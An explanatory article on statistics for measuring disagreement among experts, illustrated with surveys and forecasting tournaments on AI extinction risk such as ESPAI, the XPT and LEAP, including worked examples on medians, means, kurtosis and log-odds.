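# Measuring the size and structure of disagreement among experts

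## What it means for experts to disagree, and how a spread of answers is described

Expert elicitation means asking people with specialist knowledge to estimate something nobody can yet measure, such as next year's inflation, the date of an invention or the chance of an accident. The organizers usually report one figure, most often the mean or the median of the answers. That figure does not show how far the individual answers lie from it, or in what pattern. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and medical researchers have all developed statistics to describe this spread. These statistics measure different things, and two of them can rank the same pair of panels in opposite order.

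The choice of statistic matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI) because experts on AI differ so much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares two well-known views on P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, believes it is effectively zero. Two famous people's views are poor evidence of what the thousands of others in the field think, so researchers use surveys and forecasting panels to find out.

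Three projects supply most of the data on expert opinion about AI. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which in 2023 collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) spent four months discussing threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Since 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month.

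### Four questions in one

The question of how much experts disagree contains several smaller ones. How far apart are their answers? What shape do the answers form, such as one cluster, two clusters with a gap between them, or one cluster with a long tail? Do the same experts oppose each other on question after question, or do the sides change? How much of the total variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts?

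The sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, used most of these distinctions to check the common belief that Americans were drifting apart. By polarization they meant the extent of disagreement, not how rudely people express it, and they split it into four parts. Dispersion is how far apart opinions are. Bimodality is how far people cluster around two separate positions, with few in between. Constraint is how closely people's opinions on one issue go with their opinions on others. Consolidation is how closely opinions go with group membership, such as age or education. The scheme leaves out a person's own uncertainty, since each respondent to an attitude survey gives a single answer per item.

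### The basic statistics

Suppose five experts give the probabilities 4%, 4%, 4%, 14% and 24%. The mean is their sum divided by five, which is 10%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, which is 4%. The mode is the most common answer, also 4%. In a large survey, "mode" more often means a peak in the histogram. A distribution with one peak is called unimodal, and one with two peaks and a dip between them is called bimodal.

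The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the distances are −6, −6, −6, +4 and +14 points, and their squares add up to 320, so the variance is a fifth of that, 64. (Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of experts, which matters only in small panels.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 8 points, and unlike the variance it is in the same unit as the answers. The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the answer three quarters of the way up, here 4% and 14%, so 10 points. The answers are also skewed, or lopsided, because most are low and a few are much higher, which pulls the mean above the median.

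If the most worried expert moves from 24% to 74%, the mean doubles to 20% and the standard deviation more than triples, to about 27 points, but the median and interquartile range stay the same. Neither result is a flaw, because whether one person's change of mind should count depends on what the reader wants to know.

A margin of error describes how precisely a survey has estimated the average answer, not how much the experts disagree. It shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the standard error of the mean is 1 point for a hundred experts and 0.1 points for ten thousand, even though the experts are equally divided in both cases. Grace and colleagues warned readers that the band around their forecast for human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because the respondents had converged.

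### Three panels that look the same

Three imaginary panels of ten experts all have a mean answer of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. In the two-camp panel, five experts say 10% and five say 30%. In the lone-dissenter panel, nine say 16.7% and one says 50%. In the evenly spaced panel, the answers rise in equal steps of about 3.5 points from roughly 4% to 36%.

| | Two camps | Lone dissenter | Evenly spaced |
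|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Median | 20% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Interquartile range | 20 points | 0 points | 16 points |
| Highest minus lowest | 20 points | 33 points | 31 points |
| Average distance from the mean | 10 points | 6 points | 8.7 points |
| Skewness | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | −2 | 5.1 | −1.2 |

DiMaggio and colleagues describe the variance as the extent to which a typical pair of respondents are likely to differ. More exactly, it depends on the average *squared* difference between pairs. Two experts drawn at random from the two-camp panel are 20 points apart five times in nine and otherwise agree perfectly. In the lone-dissenter panel, four pairs in five agree perfectly and the rest are 33 points apart. In the evenly spaced panel, no pair agrees perfectly, though neighbors are close. Squaring gives large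 differences extra weight, so the few in the lone-dissenter panel count as much as the many moderate ones in the other two, and the average squared difference is the same in all three panels.

Yet these differences matter to anyone who has to act on the answers. The two-camp panel probably has an identifiable point of dispute, and nobody on it believes its median of 20%. The lone dissenter may have misread the question or may know something the others don't, but an interquartile range of zero would not show that this person exists. The evenly spaced panel has no clear division into groups.

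The last two rows of the table describe shape. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Kurtosis uses fourth powers in the same way, and subtracting 3 gives the bell curve a value of zero. DiMaggio and colleagues used this adjusted kurtosis to measure bimodality, because it is positive for a sharply peaked distribution, negative for a flat one and close to −2 for two equal, well-separated peaks (exactly −2 for the two-camp panel).

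Kurtosis works less well when the camps are unequal. For a panel with only two distinct answers, where a share q of the experts give one of them, the formula reduces to 1/(q(1−q)) − 6. An even split gives −2, but a split of 79 to 21 gives about zero, the same as a bell curve, even though the two camps are just as separate. DiMaggio and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the length of a distribution's tails. This did little harm in their study, which compared the same attitude items from year to year. The limitation is serious for estimates of AI risk, where a minority gives very high answers, and a direct test for two peaks works better.

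### Nine senses of polarization

Two decades later, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) drew finer distinctions in *Understanding Polarization*. They wanted to compare computer models of how opinions spread, and found that modelers were using "polarization" to mean nine different things. Some of the nine describe the answers as a whole. "Spread" is the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning of how far apart answers lie, whatever their shape. "Dispersion" can be any standard measure of variation, such as the average distance from the mean. "Coverage" is the share of the scale that nobody occupies, and "regionalization" is the number of empty stretches between occupied ones.

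The remaining five apply only after someone has divided the experts into groups. They measure how many groups there are, how little they overlap, how far apart their means are, how closely the members of each group agree, and how equal the groups are in size. Bramson and colleagues stress that the result depends on how the groups are chosen. An analyst can find them in the answers, by looking for dips in the histogram, or define them by something else, such as profession or region. If superforecasters in an AI survey give lower risks on average than AI specialists, that is a difference between two groups chosen in advance. That alone does not make either group a camp, meaning a group whose answers are similar to each other and separated by a gap from everyone else's.

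Only two measures on the list, average distance from the mean and equality of size, rank the two-camp panel as more polarized than the lone-dissenter panel. On a scale from 0% to 100% cut into bins of five points, both panels leave 18 of the 20 bins empty. Both have one gap and two clusters, with no overlap between the clusters and perfect agreement inside each. The lone-dissenter panel scores higher on overall range and on the distance between the clusters, 33 points against 20. Few people would call nine against one the deeper division, so equality of size must be a large part of what people ordinarily mean by polarization. Bramson and colleagues make the related point that very unequal groups may not be discernible as groups at all.

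### Several questions at once, and several beliefs in one head

A histogram of answers to a single question also doesn't show whether the same people side together on other questions. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but flips a coin each time to choose which extreme. On each issue, opinion would have maximum dispersion and perfect bimodality. But nobody would have stable allies, and DiMaggio and colleagues expect such a society to have gridlock rather than civil strife.

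Correlation across questions separates the two cases. Suppose the two-camp panel answers a second question, again with five answers of 10% and five of 30%. Each question has a variance of 100. If the same five experts give the high answer both times, the sum of an expert's two answers has a variance of 400. If coin flips decide who gives the high answers, that variance averages 200. Cronbach's alpha, the index that DiMaggio and colleagues chose, is built on this comparison and runs from about 0 in the coin-flip case to 1 when the same experts are always high. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, went further and defined political polarization as rising correlation between issues, because Americans' attitudes on single issues had become no more variable over two or three decades. For AI, the matching question is whether the experts who expect rapid progress are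 also the ones who expect disaster.

Every measure so far takes one number from each expert. A forecaster who answers "2050" may mean 2050 give or take three years, or give or take thirty. LEAP therefore asks for probabilities at several points. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of one such question, about the year in which most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. The 26 years from 2039 to 2065 are a range of stated probability, not the interquartile range of the experts' answers. The range would be just as wide if every expert had given exactly these three dates and there were no disagreement.

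Between-forecaster disagreement is the distance between experts' beliefs, and within-forecaster uncertainty is the doubt inside each expert's own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's early results. A chart that shows only the total would therefore considerably overstate how much the experts disagree.

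### Why probabilities of rare catastrophes are awkward data

Most of these statistics work best on quantities that can range freely in both directions. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits their standard deviation. If the mean answer is m, the variance is at most m(1−m), reached only when every expert answers either 0% or 100%. The standard deviation can be as high as 50 points when the mean is 50%, but only about 22 points when the mean is 5%. A panel may therefore appear more united about a rare event than about one with a mean near 50% because the answers have less room to differ.

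Because a probability can't be below zero, it can also be misleading to read a standard deviation as a band on either side of the mean. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had received ESPAI's general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The researchers' mean was 16.2% and their standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so the band would start at about −7%.

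Many answers are close to 0%, where the difference in percentage points is a poor measure of how much two people disagree. Experts who say 0.1% and 1% are less than a point apart, yet one thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of p/(1−p), that gap is about as large as the gap between 1% and 9%. However, an answer of exactly 0% has no logarithm. Kauk plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale and had to put everything at or below 0.1%, including zeros, at the bottom of the axis, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible appears at the same height as someone who gives it one chance in a thousand.

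People also answer in round numbers. ESPAI's three extinction questions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, as one would expect if a large share of respondents picked exactly those figures. Such clumps can form peaks in a histogram without reflecting distinct groups of opinion. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods discusses a more basic worry, that respondents unused to probabilities say 5% when 0.01% or 0.000001% would represent their view better. If many do, the median is too high and the true spread of beliefs at the low end is far wider than recorded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the ESPAI study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also reported many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected on a different set of questions, about what drives AI progress. They suspected that some respondents had misunderstood.

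No one can soon check forecasts of extinction by 2100 against events. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain every day will learn within months whether that was too high. Long-range forecasters get no such correction, and a single outcome would be weak evidence about whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. Karger and colleagues think this affects the forecasts. In the XPT, strong proponents of AI risk were particularly extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, which the researchers consider consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when the prospect of embarrassment is remote. That explanation is tentative, but if it is right, part of the spread in long-range estimates comes from the lack of feedback, and the same experts would disagree less on questions that resolve within a year or two.

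## AI researchers' extinction estimates: a median of 5% and a much higher mean

ESPAI contains four questions about an AI catastrophe. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, but the means ranged from 9% to 19.4%. A single number for what AI researchers believe could therefore be any of six figures, depending on the question and on whether one reports the median or the mean.

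AI Impacts said the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, but they do not appear to be public as of December 2026, so the 2023 round is still the latest with usable figures.

### The four questions

Everyone received the first question. Respondents had to assume that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

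Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause this. In the control version, they estimated the probability that it happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. The 100-year version added a 100-year time limit to the general one. In 2023 about half the respondents received the general version, and a quarter received each of the others.

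For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts invited about 4,271 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 responded (17%). In 2023 Grace and colleagues widened the pool to six venues and 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people responded (15%).

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
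| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – |
| Extinction, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Extinction, general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Extinction, control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Extinction, control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
| Extinction, 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

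The last column gives only the distance between the quartiles, but that is almost enough to work out the quartiles themselves. For the general version, the lower quartile must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile, 19 points higher, must lie between 19% and 24%. Since people mostly answer in round numbers, the quartiles are very probably 1% and 20%. That would mean roughly a quarter of researchers thought the risk was 1% or less, and another quarter thought it was 20% or more. The same reasoning suggests quartiles of 1% and 30% for the control version, and 0.1% and 20% for the 100-year version.

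### How a few high answers raise the mean

An invented panel of twenty experts shows how a median of 5% and a mean of 16% can describe the same people.

| Answer | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This panel's answers have a median of 5%, quartiles of 1% and 20%, a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which closely matches the answers to the general version of the question. Each expert adds a twentieth of their answer to the mean. The eleven who say 5% or less together add 1 percentage point, the five who say 10% or 20% add 3.5, and the four with the highest answers add 11.5. Fourteen of the twenty answers are below the mean.

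The median does not depend on how high the highest answers are. If the expert at 80% came down to 30%, the mean would fall to 13.5% and the median would not move. The mean barely depends on whether the less worried majority think the risk is 5% or nil. If all eleven experts at 5% or less switched to 0%, the mean would lose only 1 point, but the median would drop to zero.

The mean gives every researcher's estimate equal weight, which may suit someone who has to set policy under uncertainty. The median better describes what a typical researcher would say. A reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the estimates are skewed.

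The choice between median and mean also affects comparisons over time. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the most visible change between 2016 and 2022 was at the top of the distribution, where the share of respondents giving at least 50% grew from 3% to 9%. If six people in a hundred move from 5% to 50%, the mean rises by 2.7 points and the median need not change. The later fall in the mean is harder to interpret, because answers to the direct questions about extinction showed no similar fall between 2022 and 2023. It may not mean that researchers had become less worried.

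### Round answers and thresholds

The median also has a weakness: when many people pick the same few numbers, a few changed answers can move it a lot. In the invented panel, eleven experts say 5% or less and nine say 10% or more. If two of the experts who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only from 16% to 16.5%.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet in the table, the question about losing control has the higher median in both years. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, pointed out that different people answered the two questions and that the median lay close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%. A small difference between the groups could therefore make one median double the other.

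The larger 2023 sample suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The two means were 3.2 points apart, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce. Rounding probably magnified a modest but real effect of the wording. AI Impacts had already suggested one possible cause, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the broader category it belongs to.

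Round numbers also make it important to distinguish "at least 10%" from "more than 10%". In the invented panel, nine of the twenty experts (45%) give at least 10%, but only six (30%) give more than 10%, because three said exactly 10%.

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. For the extinction questions, the share was between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the version. Grace and colleagues label these shares correctly in the abstract and the chart, but in one passage of the preprint they describe the extinction figures as the share giving "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because the 51.4% must belong to the control version, the only one with a median of 10%, and no more than half of the answers can be above the median.

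The same mistake appears elsewhere. DailyAI reported the correct wording but alongside it quoted a post in which AI Impacts itself wrote that a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also describes roughly 40% of respondents as giving more than 10%.

### The median expert is not a person

Reports on surveys often say that "the median expert believes" something. This shorthand is harmless for one question but misleading when someone combines the medians from two.

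Every respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes had to add up to 100%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. These add up to 75%, so no respondent can have given all five. In 2022 the medians added up to 60%. The five means for 2023 add up to 100%, as means must when every response does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave separate estimates for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one where it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

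| Experts' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. The ratio is about five for 2050 and 2100, but more than twelve for 2030. Each figure is a ratio between two medians, so the typical expert may not believe that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five.

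For another comparison, the institute did calculate a ratio for each person, dividing their probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median of these ratios is 67%. Dividing the group medians for 2100, 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, also gives 67%, but the two methods need not agree. Suppose three experts put the AI risk at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the total risk at 10%, 12% and 50% respectively. Dividing the median AI risk (10%) by the median total risk (12%) gives 83%, but the experts' own ratios are 10%, 83% and 40%, with a median of 40%.

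### Figures that lose their meaning when quoted

Most of the conflicting means are real survey results cited without the question or year they came from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives AI researchers' mean estimate as a 14.4% risk of extinction within 100 years. That is the correct mean for the 100-year version of the question, but the question also covered disempowerment, and the median was 5%. A figure of 14% is especially easy to misattribute because it could be the 2022 mean for "extremely bad" outcomes or the 2023 mean for the 100-year version.

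A worse mistake, which AI Impacts warned against, is to think a median of 5% means that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. The median means that at least half of them give such an outcome a probability of 5% or more. In 2023, 57.8% of them did.

The same confusion occurs in specialist writing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives 2061 as the median expert's answer in ESPAI to when AI will exceed human performance, and adds that "10% answered 2026". The years resemble those of the 2016 round, whose combined forecast put a 50% probability on 2061 and a 10% probability on 2025. The 10% in that forecast is the probability that the event happens by 2025, and it would be the same if every expert had given it.

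### Do the respondents represent the field?

ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part. Among those who responded, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If everyone who did not respond would have given less than 5%, the share among all those invited would be about 9%. If they would all have given at least 5%, it would be about 94%. Because this range is so wide, the defense of the survey depends on indirect evidence about the people who did not respond.

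AI Impacts has a fair amount of evidence that its results don't just reflect the views of people already interested in AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to answer. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought about that subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

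This last result is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the median, but weaker evidence that they did not raise the mean. If one respondent in twenty were a campaigner who answered 60%, removing these campaigners would lower a mean of 16.2% to about 13.9% and probably leave the median at 5%.

One table in the preprint seems to show the opposite, but it probably contains an error. In the table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Across all respondents, 38% gave it 10% or more. For all three figures to be correct, only about 20 of the roughly 970 respondents between those two groups could have given it a probability that high.

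Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Compared with the average person invited, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, those with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The lower response rate in Asia may have lowered the estimates slightly, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

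Respondents with more years in their current field were somewhat less likely to give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. The share who did was 51.4% among those with ten or more years and 48% among those with twenty or more, so the median for the last group was below the commonly quoted 5%. AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least 5%, about the same as everyone else.

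Each version of the extinction question has fewer answers than the survey has respondents because the organizers assigned the versions at random. Some objections mistake this for people skipping the question, but the three versions together received 2,637 answers, from 95% of all respondents.

The question's wording is a more serious problem, as AI Impacts partly concedes. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people live on without power, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore simplifies it and may overstate how many researchers expect people to die out.

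AI Impacts doubts that people write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of a percent, because someone with such a belief would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It also asks what the many answers of 10% or 50% would mean if people did this. These arguments are persuasive for the median but don't settle how to read the lowest answers. Grace thinks that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may well stand for probabilities far below 1%.

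### Why the 2026 figures are not a trend

Newer surveys have found higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%.

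| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 (ESPAI, general version) | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
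| Audience at Harvard | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | In the 40–60% range | 50.5% |

The medians rise from 5% in the top row to 10%, 25% and then about 50%. Each row differs from the others in at least one way that could account for the increase, so the rise does not necessarily reflect growing alarm.

The survey respondents are not comparable. Most people who attend a summit on existential security have already decided that the danger is worth devoting their careers to, and people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also unlikely to be typical. The Harvard researchers list this self-selection as a likely reason for their high figure, along with changes to the question, answers in broad ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. The data can't separate the effect of that progress from the effects of the other three factors.

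The outcomes differ too. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would not count under ESPAI's extinction questions, and permanent disempowerment that killed nobody would not count under LEAP. Either outcome could happen without the other, so it isn't clear which should be more probable. The summit question did not mention AI as the cause. One of its respondents put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

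The severity of the outcome alone can greatly change experts' answers. In the same LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62%. Their median for the death of over a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%, even assuming rapid progress.

LEAP's 10% is also conditional on rapid progress, so it isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, which covers all possible futures. For example, an expert who gave 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, and thought that these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, would have an overall estimate of 6%.

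Surveys of attitudes are open to the same mistake. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns whether frontier development should slow down or stop and the second concerns which global speed of progress inspires most optimism.

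One can compare, with some care, how divided each group is. The safety leaders had a standard deviation of 24 points, almost the same as the 23 points for ESPAI's general version. Their quartiles were 14% and 50%, so their interquartile range was 36 points, nearly twice the AI researchers' 19. On the log-odds scale, however, the researchers were more divided. The odds at their upper quartile (about 20%) were about 25 times those at their lower quartile (about 1%), compared with about 6 times for the safety leaders.

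## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude

Whether ESPAI's researchers or the safety leaders look more divided depends on whether we measure the difference between answers or their ratio. This choice matters much more in the XPT, where the highest answer to one question about AI was about a hundred billion times the lowest, a gap of about eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

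### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to take part. The experts covered several fields, and only 29 AI specialists answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

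*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

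The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. The organizers also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments. Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who understand other forecasters well also tend to judge the future well. Some evidence supports this assumption for short-range questions, but there is none yet for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

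Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000. This outcome is narrower than the one in ESPAI, which also included permanent disempowerment.

| Deadline | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 points | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 points | 37 |
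| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 points | 8 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagree least about 2030 and most about 2100. In ratios the order is exactly the reverse.

Comparisons between dangers also depend on whether disagreement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction by 2100, the gap is about five times as wide for AI, since the medians for nuclear war were only 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. But the experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 7.9 times for AI, so the disagreement is nearly the same when measured as a ratio.

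### What the raw answers look like

Medians conceal most of the spread in this tournament. The pseudonymous author titotal, writing on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, plotted the logarithm of every answer in the raw data. The 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction caused by AI by 2100 gave estimates spanning eleven orders of magnitude. On an ordinary chart, most of their estimates form a single clump near zero, but estimates within the clump differ by factors of thousands or millions.

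The 29 AI experts were closer together on 2100. Apart from two very low answers, they ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. titotal's sequel, *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows that their answers about 2030 were much more scattered, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Answers from a separate group of 15 experts on existential risk in general also varied far more for 2030 than for 2100, where they differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

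titotal was unsure why people disagree more about the near future. One possible explanation is that a short deadline magnifies disagreement about timing. For example, two experts might both think that very powerful AI, once it exists, has a 5% chance of causing extinction. If one gives a 10% chance that such AI arrives early enough that it could cause extinction by 2030, and the other gives 0.001%, their extinction estimates for 2030 are 0.5% and 0.00005%, a ratio of ten thousand. If they give 95% and 80% for 2100, their extinction estimates for that date are 4.75% and 4%.

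The disagreement within groups was also much larger than the gap between their medians. The medians for 2100 differ by a factor of eight, which is less than one order of magnitude, while the individual answers span eleven. Two extreme forecasters are enough to create a wide range, so a fairer comparison leaves out the extremes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the answers of all 163 participants who gave a figure for AI extinction to annual risks. Converted back to the whole period, the 5th percentile of the nonzero answers is about one in a million and the 95th is about 37%, a difference of a factor of almost 400,000.

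So knowing that someone is a superforecaster and not an AI expert tells a reader rather little about their estimate. The factor of eight between the groups is 0.9 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and titotal estimates the standard deviation within a typical group at about 2 units. By a rough calculation, group membership would account for about 5% of the total variance in the logarithms if the two groups were equally large.

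### Spread on a logarithmic scale

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). They are easiest to read in base 10, where one unit is a tenfold change in the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has about −2, 0.1% has about −3 and one in a million has about −6.

Below about 10%, the log-odds are almost identical to the logarithm of the probability, which is what titotal used. The two differ at high probabilities, so the choice matters for any panel that includes people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. The plain logarithms of 90% and 99% are only 0.04 apart, although the person who says 90% gives humanity ten times the chance of survival. On the log-odds scale, the two estimates are 1.04 apart, about as far as 10% is from 1%.

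The log-scale standard deviation and interquartile range are the usual statistics, calculated after converting each answer to base-10 log-odds. If the converted answers form a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 means that about 68% of the answers have odds within a factor of 100 of the median odds. An interquartile range of 5 means that the odds at the upper quartile are 100,000 times those at the lower quartile.

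In a hypothetical example, four experts on one panel answer 1%, 1%, 1% and 40%, and four on another answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1% and 3%. With so few people, the midpoint of the two lowest answers can serve as the lower quartile and the midpoint of the two highest as the upper quartile.

| | 1%, 1%, 1%, 40% | 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1%, 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 16.9 points | 1.2 points |
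| Interquartile range of probabilities | 19.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| Interquartile range of log-odds | 0.91 | 3.25 |

The first panel's standard deviation is about fourteen times the second's in percentage points, but less than half of the second's in log-odds. This is because each scale gives extra weight to a different kind of estimate. The expert who says 40% accounts for three quarters of the first panel's variance in percentage points, while the expert who says 0.0001% accounts for more than half of the second panel's variance in log-odds.

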